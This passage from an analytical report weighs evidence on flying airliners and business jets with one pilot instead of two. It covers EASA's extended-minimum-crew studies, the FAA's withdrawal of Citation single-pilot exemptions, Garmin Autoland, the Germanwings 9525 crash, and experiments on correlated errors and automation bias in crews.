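| Prestwick | Shannon | Longer runway and better weather |
| Prestwick | London | Calculated landing distance too long |
| Keflavik | London | Calculated landing distance too long |

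The two changes to London may have been for the worse, so these four cases should not simply be counted as errors that a second pilot caught. London was about an hour further away, and both aircraft had lost their main hydraulic systems. Three crews had left the thrust reversers out of their landing calculations, although the reversers still worked, and this made the nearer runways look too short. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had left them out on purpose. In both London cases, two pilots were available to question the figures.

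The trial also included no runs with both pilots on duty throughout. Full crews might have made better first choices or the same mistakes.

### How hard the hydraulic failure was

Pilots flying alone rated the mental demand of the hydraulic failure at a median of 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The median fell to 6.8 once the captain was back on duty. Individual ratings of the solo phase ranged from 0 to 10, with two pilots at each extreme. All the pilots switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot and turned it back on after an automated warning, rather than a second pilot, alerted him.

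Pilots warned that such a failure is unusually easy to handle alone in an A350, because so much of the aircraft's automation keeps working. They expected the same problem to be far harder in an A320 or an A330. ECAM also identified both hydraulic faults clearly, so the trial provides little evidence about failures that pilots could reasonably interpret differently, where a second judgement should matter most. Several crews suggested false airspeed readings as a harder test, though they thought such a failure very unlikely on the A350.

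How the captain caught up may matter in those cases. Some captains read the ECAM pages themselves, while others let their colleague explain. An explanation includes what the captain missed while asleep, but Rutten and colleagues point out that it may also bias the captain towards the diagnosis already made. Reading the displays before hearing the explanation would keep the two pilots' judgements more separate. The returning captains in the American drive shaft runs may have been biased in the same way.

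### What the conclusion means

The burden of proof lies with whoever wants the change, so a proposal can fail EASA's test even if it would turn out to be safe. The researchers named three main obstacles: detecting incapacitation, coping with sleep inertia, and replacing the second pilot's cross-checks.

This result is partly due to missing information. The researchers could not judge how well the proposed monitoring systems and briefing aids would work because the manufacturers had not described them in enough detail. The manufacturers may have wanted to protect their designs, or may not have finished them. The simulator evidence was also limited, since nine crews are enough to show that a problem exists but not how often it would occur.

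But more disclosure would not remove every objection. Aircraft systems can check predictable actions, but the researchers found no way to check all of a lone pilot's decisions. Better tools for some decisions seem feasible. Pilots in the A350 trial suggested a system that would recommend diversion airports based on weather, runway conditions and any failures aboard. It might well have ruled out Lisbon, and it might have shown the crews bound for London that a nearer runway was long enough. It would be less useful if its own sensors misread a failure.

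The researchers concluded that at least as much remains to be solved for SiPO. If the only pilot collapses close to the ground, the aircraft has to detect this almost instantly, then choose an airport and land. Rutten and colleagues conclude that a single-pilot airliner must in practice be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would mainly be there to make decisions when something unforeseen happened. A second opinion seems most valuable for these decisions, and the pilot might have to start making them suddenly after hours of monitoring.

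### Who wants what, and who would pay

Airbus, which would gain from selling an aircraft that needs fewer pilots, called its 2022 presentation on eMCO "An ambition for long haul flights". Airbus joined the project's consultation group with two other aircraft makers, Dassault and Embraer.

Airlines took part through their trade body, the International Air Transport Association. Leaving one pilot alone could save them money only if regulators also extended working hours, which could create a new risk. If a crew may legally reach its destination only because both pilots have rested on the way, waking one early could force the flight to land somewhere else. The lone pilot would then have a commercial reason to delay waking the other.

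The A350 pilots raised this worry themselves, and there were signs of it even in the simulator. Five of the nine lone pilots called the captain only after a doctor on board had asked for an immediate landing. One pilot said operational pressure was the main reason for not waking the captain sooner. Pilots who called early tended to have a lower workload. Clear rules about when to wake a colleague would help, but it is difficult to write a rule for an illness that keeps changing.

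Pilots' unions oppose eMCO, and they have jobs to protect as well as safety concerns. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, as calling pilots' concerns "real, substantiated, and now supported by science". That is fair for incapacitation and cross-checking, where the researchers found no adequate replacement for a second pilot, but too strong for sleep inertia, since the project's own trial found no effect on performance. IFALPA also said the study was not a final verdict.

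*eMCO Medical Considerations* (2025), a commentary hosted by ALPA, argues that eMCO can go ahead only if someone develops both reliable crew monitoring and automation that can keep the flight safe until the resting pilot takes over. A manufacturer could in principle meet those conditions.

EASA has no pilots to pay or aircraft to sell, but it began work on new rules after manufacturers approached it, and it was nervous about the publicity. Ferraiuolo (2025) records in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that in September 2023 the agency asked the team to stop updating and promoting the project's website. The team also stayed off LinkedIn and out of public conferences. This limited public discussion but is poor evidence that EASA steered the findings, which disappointed the companies that had asked for the change. The reports are the contractors' opinion and do not bind the agency, so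 their June 2025 conclusion on eMCO was only advice.

The FAA and ICAO both belonged to the consultation group, but advising on the study did not commit either body to allowing or forbidding eMCO. At a workshop in February 2024, an FAA representative asked whether the research covered medical events that could incapacitate a pilot, according to minutes published by EASA.

Work on the technology continued after the researchers had finished. A report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes an EU-funded project called RESPONSE and covers the year to August 2025. The project deals with assistance systems that would reduce a pilot's workload during eMCO, and autonomous systems that could take over if the only pilot on a SiPO flight became incapacitated.

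## One pilot alone: small jets, automatic landing and Germanwings 9525

Airlines may not yet fly large jets with only one pilot from take-off to landing, but many people fly small jets alone, and some of those jets can land themselves if the pilot collapses. Airline pilots are also alone, usually for a few minutes, whenever a colleague leaves the cockpit. These flights provide evidence from real emergencies, though without the controls of a simulator experiment.

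### One pilot on both sides of the comparison

On 28 September 2026 the FAA ended an arrangement that for more than forty years had let pilots fly certain Cessna Citations alone. The FAA had approved these business jets, which weigh over 12,500 pounds (5,670 kg), for a crew of two. A pilot could fly one alone after training and a check with a company that held an exemption. *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that many of these companies broke the conditions of their exemptions. The FAA found incomplete records, flight training on devices that the exemption did not allow, and improper checks with falsified records. Thirteen of the 14 exemption holders lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended.

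The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that these Citations, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of Citation models it had approved for one pilot.

Both groups of aircraft had one pilot, so the figure does not show that one pilot is twice as dangerous as two. The gap may come from the aircraft, since some of the approved models need extra equipment before one person may fly them. It may also come from pilots who never had a proper check. The FAA's comparison cannot separate the two explanations. If the equipment matters most, the figure fits Harris's view that a single-pilot aircraft needs a cockpit designed for one person.

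The agency counted accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown. If the two-pilot models flew half as many hours as the others, their hourly accident rate would be four times theirs. If they flew twice as many, the hourly rates would be equal. The FAA may also have counted jets that always flew with two pilots, because it describes the basis of the rate only as the "total number of aircraft". If so, the rate for jets flown by one pilot would be higher than the FAA's figure.

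Even the number of pilots on a flight can be hard to establish. In December 2025 a Citation II crashed while returning to the airport at Statesville, North Carolina, killing all seven people aboard. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* reports that one was an experienced airline-rated pilot and another was his son, who had a private licence but was not qualified as the required second pilot. The FAA correctly cites the crash as a flight without a qualified second pilot, although the captain was not the only licensed pilot aboard. Investigators have not yet determined the cause.

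Two groups representing business aviation and Citation pilots asked the FAA for a 90-day pause, complaining that the agency had not released the accident data, so nobody else could check the analysis (AVweb, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). Their complaint is reasonable where the accident rate is concerned, but it does not address the evidence of falsified checks. In October, FAA head Bryan Bedford said he was open to an alternative, perhaps with more training and modified aircraft, if it gave an equivalent level of safety (AVweb, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*).

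### Why raw accident rates mislead

When the FAA granted the first of these exemptions in 1984, some people objected on safety grounds. The agency replied that no data specifically showed that the lighter Citations flown by one pilot were less safe than the heavier ones flown by two. It also expected the exemption to produce data that would help it decide whether to change the general rule. Four decades later, the comparison it published still did not include the heavier Citations flown by two pilots.

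A simple count of accidents with one pilot and with two would not settle the matter either, because different people tend to make the two kinds of flight. A lone pilot may be an owner who flies occasionally, while a two-pilot crew often flies for a living. Suppose that owners have two accidents per 100,000 hours and professionals have 0.5, and that a second pilot makes no difference to either. Suppose also that owners fly 80 percent of the single-pilot hours but only 10 percent of the two-pilot hours:

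- **One pilot:** 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 accidents per 100,000 hours
- **Two pilots:** 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65 accidents per 100,000 hours

Flights with one pilot would then have 2.6 times the accident rate, although the second pilot prevented nothing.

Long flights also look safer per hour because they include more hours of quiet cruise for each landing. Lone pilots, on the other hand, can look safer than they are if they stay on the ground in weather that a crew of two would accept. A fairer study would follow the same pilots in the same type of aircraft, both alone and with a colleague, and record the hours, landings and weather in each case. The Citation exemptions could have provided such data if the FAA had made pilots report the hours they flew alone.

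### How an aircraft lands itself

Lone pilots are most obviously vulnerable to collapse. Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, sells a system called Autoland for that emergency. The FAA first certified it in 2020, and by October 2026 it was in more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models, according to Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone aboard presses a button, or the system starts by itself after the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. A loss of cabin pressure can also lead to automatic activation.
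2. The system selects an airport, using factors such as the distance and the length of the runway.
3. It plots a route that avoids high ground and bad weather.
4. It transmits a spoken message telling air traffic control where and when the aircraft will land.
5. It flies the approach, lands, and shows the passengers how to get out.

Many airliners can already land automatically in poor visibility, but their pilots choose the runway and prepare the aircraft first. Autoland, an emergency system, does those jobs too. It therefore provides a replacement for the pilot, one of the four things a second pilot provides, in aircraft that may have only one pilot. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FAA and EASA approved it for another aircraft type, the Pilatus PC-12 PRO. Approval as an emergency backup does not mean that either regulator considers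 it a substitute for a second airline pilot.

Autoland is mainly meant for a working aircraft whose pilot is too ill to fly. It has to move the flight controls and adjust the power, and it needs accurate position and airspeed data. It would probably have been useless on United 232, whose flight controls had stopped working. The false airspeed readings on Air France 447 and the loss of both generators in the NASA and FAA experiment each disconnected the autopilot, which an automatic landing would need. Designers could protect against some of these failures with separate sensors and power supplies, but those wouldn't help if the system couldn't control the aircraft.

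### Two conscious pilots and an automatic landing

Autoland's first real emergency was on 20 December 2025, over Colorado. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. Thurber (2025) reports in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* that Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing near Denver.

Early reports wrongly described the pilot as incapacitated, as Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) acknowledged after the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, made a statement. The cabin had rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and an emergency descent mode engaged automatically. Daleo reports in *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* that the operator's chief executive told CBS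 that Autoland also activated by itself because of the cabin pressure.

The pilots then decided to leave it on. The operator said they wanted to keep uncertainty to a minimum and were ready to take back control if anything went wrong, according to *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a report by Bulgaria's national broadcaster, BNT. The system alerted the control tower to expect an automatic emergency landing in 19 minutes. Photographs taken afterwards show the two pilots walking calmly down the steps.

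Their decision seems sensible, because they had a fault they did not understand and the automation was already taking them to a suitable runway. But the account of what they thought and did comes from their employer. The FAA said only that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that the system had activated, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The FAA opened an investigation, while the NTSB was still considering whether to start one.

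The landing is good evidence that Autoland can work outside tests and demonstrations, even in an aircraft with one serious fault. It is weaker evidence about a pilot who is alone, because two conscious pilots were monitoring the system and could have stopped it.

One success is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed one time in ten would still have a 90 percent chance of working the first time. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, found that this was still the only recorded real-world activation ten months later. More evidence may come slowly. If each of the 2,500 aircraft flew 200 hours a year, and their pilots collapsed as rarely as airline pilots do, about once in a million hours, Autoland would be needed about once every two years. Engineers would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95 percent sure that it fails less than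 once in 100 emergencies, so they have to rely mostly on tests.

### Germanwings 9525

An automatic landing system is designed for a pilot who can't act. On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 operated by Germanwings, a low-cost airline in the Lufthansa group, was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The pilot alone in the cockpit deliberately crashed it in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

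The BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Early in the cruise, the captain handed the radio work to the co-pilot and left the cockpit. Half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend. The buzzer for the cockpit door sounded about four minutes after the captain left, followed by calls on the interphone, knocking, and finally violent blows on the door. The co-pilot did not answer the captain or air traffic control. The aircraft hit the mountains about ten minutes after it began to descend.

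Airliners have strong cockpit doors because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this A320, someone outside could enter an emergency code if the pilots seemed to be incapacitated. The door would unlock after 15 seconds unless a pilot inside moved a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes. This let a colleague reach an unconscious pilot, and let the pilots keep out a hijacker who had learned the code. The investigators wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides", and this one could not protect the passengers from a conscious pilot who wanted to keep everyone out.

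The automation on Germanwings 9525 did not prevent the crash either. The autopilot followed the co-pilot's settings until impact, and he did not respond to the ground-proximity warning that sounded for the last 25 seconds. A computer could in principle reject an altitude setting that would take the aircraft into a mountain, but a determined pilot might then switch off the autopilot and fly by hand.

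The co-pilot had concealed his illness from his employer. He had recovered from a severe depression in 2009, but in December 2014 he began to have symptoms again, possibly of a depressive episode with psychosis. He saw several doctors, one of whom recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but none of them told the aviation authorities. The BEA thinks he probably feared losing his right to fly, and he had no insurance to replace the income he would have lost.

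The Germanwings co-pilot had flown on 35 days in the three months before the crash, and no pilot who flew with him reported a concern. This counts against the idea that a second pilot will reliably spot mental decline. Pilots may fly with the same colleague only a few times, and they are not trained to recognise an illness that someone is hiding.

There was one earlier chance to notice something wrong, on the flight to Barcelona that morning. While the captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot repeatedly selected an altitude of 100 feet during a descent that controllers had ordered. The BEA thinks this may have been a rehearsal. He returned to a normal setting just before the captain asked to come back in. Another pilot in the cockpit would probably have questioned the 100-foot setting, though a flight attendant might not have understood it.

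### The two-person rule

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, including one qualified pilot, or take an equivalent precaution. When a pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually come in to open and close the door, not to judge how the other pilot was flying. The BEA thought another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal person's narrowed thinking.

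In 2016, EASA gave airlines more freedom to decide whether to keep the rule, and Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped it the following year. The main objection was that an additional person in the cockpit could create a new security risk. German unions representing pilots and flight attendants had already suggested abolishing the rule in 2015. However, EASA knew of no incident caused by a flight attendant's presence in the cockpit, although airlines in many countries had long used the procedure.

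Neither side had much evidence. EASA's task force wanted to evaluate the rule after a year, but deliberate crashes are so rare that a year without one would have been normal whether the rule worked or not.

Earlier cases give some idea of what a colleague can do. The BEA searched records back to 1980 and listed 12 accidents and incidents that involved possible deliberate acts or a crew member's mental disorder. In eight of them, it is reasonably clear where the other pilot was when the trouble began:

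| Other pilot's position | Flights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In the cockpit with a pilot who was unwell but did not try to crash | British Airways 1996, Air Canada 2008, JetBlue 2012, Condor 2015 | All diverted and landed, with no deaths |
| In the cockpit with a pilot who put the aircraft into a fatal descent | Japan Airlines 1982, Royal Air Maroc 1994 | 24 and 44 deaths |
| Outside the cockpit | EgyptAir 1999, LAM 2013 | 217 and 33 deaths |

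On the JetBlue flight, the captain talked incoherently about religion, then left the cockpit. The first officer had an off-duty captain come in to help, and they landed while passengers restrained the sick captain. On the Japan Airlines flight, the captain pushed the nose down at 164 feet, and the co-pilot could not pull it back up. On the EgyptAir flight, the captain returned to the cockpit and tried to save the aircraft while the relief co-pilot kept pushing the nose down. Investigators could not establish why the co-pilot did this.

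A second pilot therefore protects well against a colleague who is confused or frightened, but much less well against one who is trying to crash, especially near the ground. The list is too short to give success rates, and it probably misses cases in which somebody calmed a colleague down and nobody reported it.

Germanwings 9525 supports both sides of the dispute over the second pilot. If the captain had stayed in the cockpit, he could at least have tried to reverse the descent. But the danger came from a crew member, and a crew of two has twice as many people who might be dangerous. If any one pilot has a chance *p* of trying to crash a flight, and a colleague has a chance *s* of preventing it, the risk is *p* with one pilot and about 2*p*(1 − *s*) with two. For this danger alone, two pilots are safer only if *s* is more than one half.

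Nobody knows the value of *s*. It includes attempts that never happen because someone else is present, and these don't appear in accident records. It also depends on how often pilots are alone, because someone planning an attempt can wait until then, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. Under eMCO, he would have had up to two and a half hours alone.

The aviation doctors' 1 percent rule relies on a healthy second pilot to take over. The BEA argued that a second pilot cannot provide the same protection against mental illness that leads a pilot to endanger the aircraft. It suggested that the risk of failing to detect such illness should be held to 0.01 percent, a target a hundred times stricter. But it doubted that doctors could meet that target, because routine psychiatric tests often miss an illness that comes and goes or that a pilot is hiding. It recommended closer follow-up of pilots with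 a history of mental illness, and financial protection for those who lose their licence, so that pilots would have less reason to fly when unwell.

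## When two people make the same mistake as the machine

Two healthy pilots who are doing their best can still misread the same failure. Real crews probably fall between pilots whose errors are unrelated and pilots who always err together.

### How often both are wrong

Let *p* be the probability that each pilot misjudges a failure, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one pilot's error gives no clue to whether the other has erred, and 1 if they always err on the same failures. The probability that both are wrong is:

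*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. With *p* at 10 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation, *r* | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 83.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 86.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

A correlation of 0.3 sounds modest, but it nearly quadruples the rate at which both pilots are wrong.

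Pilots can have correlated errors without influencing each other, because some failures are harder to diagnose than others. Suppose the displays are misleading in one failure out of ten. Each pilot gets 60 percent of those failures wrong, and about 4.4 percent of the others. Each is then wrong about 10 percent of the time overall, and both are wrong about 3.8 percent of the time, a correlation of about 0.3.

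Almost all of these shared errors occur when a failure makes the displays misleading. In those cases both pilots are wrong 36 percent of the time, compared with about 0.2 percent for other failures. An average over all failures would therefore overstate how dependable the second pilot is in a case like the hydraulic readings on Qantas 32, where every screen may have drawn on the same bad data.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. It counts each judgement as either right or wrong, but pilots can be wrong in different ways. If one blames a fuel leak and the other a faulty gauge, and the real cause is something else, their disagreement still gives them a reason to look again.

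### Settling the disagreement

Disagreement helps the pilots only if they choose the right answer. With two possible answers, exactly one pilot is wrong with probability 2(1 − *r*) × *p*(1 − *p*). Let *q* be the chance that the crew picks the right answer when the pilots disagree. The crew's total error is the probability that both pilots are wrong, plus (1 − *q*) times the probability that exactly one is.

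At a correlation of 0.3, the pilots disagree in 12.6 percent of cases. If they always resolve these disagreements correctly, they are wrong only when both started out wrong, which is 3.7 percent of cases. If they resolve 80 percent of them correctly, they are wrong in about 6.2 percent of cases. If they toss a coin, they are wrong in 10 percent, the same as one pilot alone.

If a coin toss settles their disagreements, the crew is wrong 10 percent of the time, however correlated the two pilots' errors are. Two pilots who were never wrong at the same time would disagree more often, but the coin toss would also reject more right answers. A crew that usually follows the wrong pilot when the two disagree, perhaps because that pilot argues more forcefully, does worse than either pilot would alone.

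If the senior pilot always prevails, the crew is exactly as good as the senior pilot. Deferring in this way may be better than an open argument between people of different ability. Suppose that a captain misreads 5 percent of failures and a first officer 15 percent, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 18.5 percent of cases, and the captain is right in about 77 percent of those, so the crew must settle more than 77 percent of its disagreements correctly to do better than the captain alone. Settling them by coin toss would give the crew an error rate of 10 percent, twice the captain's.

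But the first officer is right in almost a quarter of the disagreements. In this example, the first officer correctly reads 85 percent of the failures that the captain misreads. A captain who dismisses every objection therefore loses the chance to correct most of their own errors.

How well a crew settles disagreements depends on what it can check. If the pilots disagree about the altitude a controller cleared them to, they can ask the controller, so an ordinary cross-check usually ends with the right answer. If they disagree about what an unfamiliar failure means, they may have nothing to consult except the aircraft itself.

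### Judging faint images in pairs

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) tested whether pairs of people can settle disagreements about what they have just seen. *Joint perceptual decision-making* describes the procedure in detail. Two people sat at right angles to each other in a dark room, each with their own screen. Both screens showed the same two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display contained six striped patches, and in one display a single patch had slightly stronger contrast than the rest.

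Each person pressed a button to say which display had the odd patch. If both gave the same answer, the next trial began. If they differed, they talked for as long as they liked and agreed on a joint answer. The experimenters could therefore compare each person's separate judgement with the pair's, which accident investigators can rarely do.

The experimenters measured performance by how steeply a person's choices shifted towards the right answer as the difference in contrast grew. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that pairs made significantly better decisions together than their better member made alone. This held when both people saw about equally well on the task and could communicate freely, even if nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. When one person saw much better than the other, the pair did worse than its better member.

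The researchers' model explains both results by assuming that partners share how sure they feel rather than everything they saw. It works like this:

1. Each person gets an impression of the difference in contrast, blurred by random noise. A person's sensitivity, *s*, is higher when the noise is smaller.
2. Each person's confidence is the strength of the impression divided by the usual size of their own noise.
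3. When the two disagree, the pair follows whoever is more confident.

Following the more confident person amounts to adding the two confidences, with opposite signs for opposite answers, and acting on the total. The useful signal in that total grows with *s*₁ + *s*₂. The two sources of noise partly cancel, so together they are only √2 times as large as one. The pair's sensitivity is therefore:

(*s*₁ + *s*₂) ÷ √2

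Two equally sensitive observers are about 41 percent more sensitive together than either is alone. If the weaker observer is half as sensitive as the stronger, the pair is only 6 percent better than the stronger alone. If the weaker is 30 percent as sensitive, the pair is about 8 percent worse. The pair matches the stronger observer when the weaker has about 41 percent of the stronger's sensitivity.

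Very unequal pairs do worse than the stronger observer alone because they give equally confident judgements the same weight. Noise accounts for more of what the weaker observer sees, so that observer's confident judgements are less likely to be correct. If the partners knew how good each of them was and weighted their confidence accordingly, the weaker observer would always improve the pair's performance. With a weaker observer at 30 percent of the stronger one's sensitivity, the gain would be about 4 percent.

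*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, a paper from January 2026, notes that partners' confidence ratings tend to move towards each other over repeated trials. This may help equally able partners use the same scale, but it could hide the better observer's advantage in an unequal pair.

The gain also depends on each observer's noise being independent of the other's. If the noise in two equal observers' impressions had a correlation of 0.5, the model's gain would fall from 41 percent to about 15 percent, and with identical noise it would disappear. Pilots who look at the same false reading are closer to having identical noise than Bahrami's volunteers were, since the volunteers' screens were always accurate and their errors came only from their own perception.

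The laboratory pairs also had many trials to learn how their partners talked, whereas a crew may meet a strange failure only once. And the captain may sound surer than the first officer because of rank or habit, not because the captain has seen more. The experiment is strong evidence that two people can combine separate judgements, but much weaker evidence that a flight crew under pressure will do so.

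### When a partner makes people less careful

So far this report has used the same *p* whether a pilot is alone or has company, but *p* may differ between the two. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards might make the plants less secure.

One of his reasons was common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats all the safeguards, as when the burst disc on United 232 disabled three separate hydraulic systems. Another was social shirking, or taking less care because somebody else is supposed to be checking too. The last was overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

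Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of the three ideas, including common-mode error. Because the effect follows from the simulation's assumptions, the result doesn't show how often real guards or pilots behave that way.

Sagan's argument also applies less strongly to a crew of two than to a large group. In one of his calculations, each additional person makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable. The group still becomes more reliable when it grows to two or three people, and only a larger group does worse than one person. Bunn points out in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but that adding guards could still bring a substantial benefit. Sagan acknowledged this himself.

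Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), looked for shirking in an experiment with 36 people, nearly all of them students. Working on a computer, the volunteers ordered chemicals for an imaginary chemical plant, exchanged coolant, and supervised an automatic system that reported the state of each reaction chamber and its planned next step. To check a report fully, they had to click on two readings.

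Some participants supervised the system alone. Others believed they shared this one job with the person at the next workstation, whom they could not see or talk to. They understood that the experimenters would judge only the team's performance and would count a fault as found if either of them found it.

Of 144 reports, people working alone fully checked an average of 112, while people with a partner checked 85 each. The gap widened over time because those working alone began to check slightly more and those with a partner slightly less. Two partners together carried out about 169 full checks, but 44 of these duplicated the other person's work, which left 125 reports checked by at least one partner.

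Cymek and colleagues conclude that shirking fully cancelled the benefit of the second person, because teams checked only slightly more reports (125 against 112) and the difference was not statistically significant. That conclusion is a little too strong, since an experiment this small could easily miss a real but modest advantage. The automatic system also never made a mistake, so the experiment measured effort and not how many faults people caught.

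In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people with a partner found 25 percent fewer faults than people working alone, and even together the partners did no better than one person.

A drop of that size could wipe out the advantage. If someone working alone catches 90 percent of faults, a 25 percent drop leaves each partner catching 67.5 percent. The pair then catches 89.4 percent, assuming their misses are unrelated. If someone working alone catches only 60 percent, the same drop leaves the pair catching 70 percent, so the second person still helps.

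The 2018 experiments also tested feedback on individual performance as a remedy. Participants who expected this feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. Participants took less care mainly when nobody would know who had done the work.

### Omission and commission errors

People can also leave the checking to the machine instead of a colleague, a tendency called automation bias. It leads to two types of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice from the automation. Two people who rely on the same machine can easily make either mistake together.

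Before testing pairs, the psychologist Linda Skitka had to establish that the automation caused the errors, since people also miss things without it. Her report for NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students flew a simple simulation on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

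The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid had clearly made students less watchful. It still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though an accurate gauge or map on the same screen showed that it was wrong. Yet they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the job tended to make more errors, which resembles what happens when people share a job with a partner.

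### Crews of one and two

Skitka's next experiment had 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Those working alone did everything. In each pair, one student, the pilot, steered and pressed all the buttons. The other, the co-pilot, helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, a stand-in for radio and navigation work. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

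The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, the crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. The published article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), states that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make either type of error.

This is the main experimental evidence against relying on a second person to catch a machine's mistakes. It is strong enough to rule out the most optimistic view, in which both members of a pair watch as well as a person alone, their misses are unrelated, and the pilot acts whenever either of them notices something. If that were true, the overall average of 1.85 would mean that people alone missed about 2.6 of the six unannounced events and pairs missed about 1.1. That gap is roughly four times the standard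 error for 96 crews, so the statistical test would almost certainly have detected it.

The experiment cannot establish that pairs and individuals are equally likely to miss events. Pairs might have missed half an event fewer on average, and a study of this size could easily have failed to detect the difference. A reduction of that size would matter in an airliner, though it would be far smaller than expected if the two people judged independently.

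Skitka also varied the training:

| What the students learned | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| People tend to make omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

The fullest training cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Telling students they must check made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. None of the training reduced omission errors. This may be because people can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but have no cue to look for an event that nobody announces.

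To find out why people follow wrong instructions, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine an emergency on an aircraft. They hear a bang and smell smoke, and then the aircraft's computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, knowing each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

Overall, the students did not favour the computer but went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka infers that people make commission errors in the simulation because they fail to look at other information, not because they look at it and then discount it. That seems right but incomplete, because the students in this study had plenty of time and had both readings in front of them. A busy person may look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

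Students also varied around the average, with some consistently favouring the computer and others the gauges. Two people with opposite habits would be less likely to make the same mistake, but they will be paired only by chance unless somebody chooses crews for this.

### From students to airline pilots

Skitka mentions a related experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center, in which professional pilots flew in crews of two and automation bias remained a problem. The experiment is evidence that a second trained pilot does not eliminate the bias, but it doesn't show how much a second pilot reduces it, because no pilots flew alone for comparison. The finding that pairs did no better than individuals comes from the students.

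Several features of the student experiment put the pairs at a disadvantage. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds. In that time, a co-pilot had to look up from a multiplication problem, notice the gauge, and get the pilot to press the right button. Many failures in an airliner last much longer. In the NASA and FAA experiment, for example, crews had minutes to respond to the hydraulic leak.

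Airline pilots also have more definite duties than the students did. A pilot who skips the joint check that some switches require does so in front of a colleague, which is closer to the conditions in which people expected individual feedback and did not shirk. But being observed helps only with checks that others can see, and nobody can tell whether a monitoring pilot who is looking at the airspeed is thinking about it.

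Another person's presence can increase effort as well as reduce it. Skitka cites a 1920 experiment in which 93 percent of people came up with more word associations in company than alone. She also cites a 1989 experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Both effects are plausible in a cockpit, and some pilots in Faulhaber's simulator study were more thorough with a colleague beside them.

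Working through a procedure aloud resembles the 1920 task, and watching instruments during a long cruise resembles the 1989 task. This would explain why crews can be good at running checklists together and still miss a slow change that triggers no alarm.

The students may even have had one advantage over airline pilots. Their aid made about a dozen mistakes in an hour or less, which gave them frequent reminders to check it. A pilot may go months without noticing a fault in an autopilot or a warning system. In the chemical plant experiment, where the automation never failed, people with a partner checked it less as time went on. When both pilots in a crew have learned from experience that the machine is nearly always right, both have a good reason to attend to other things.

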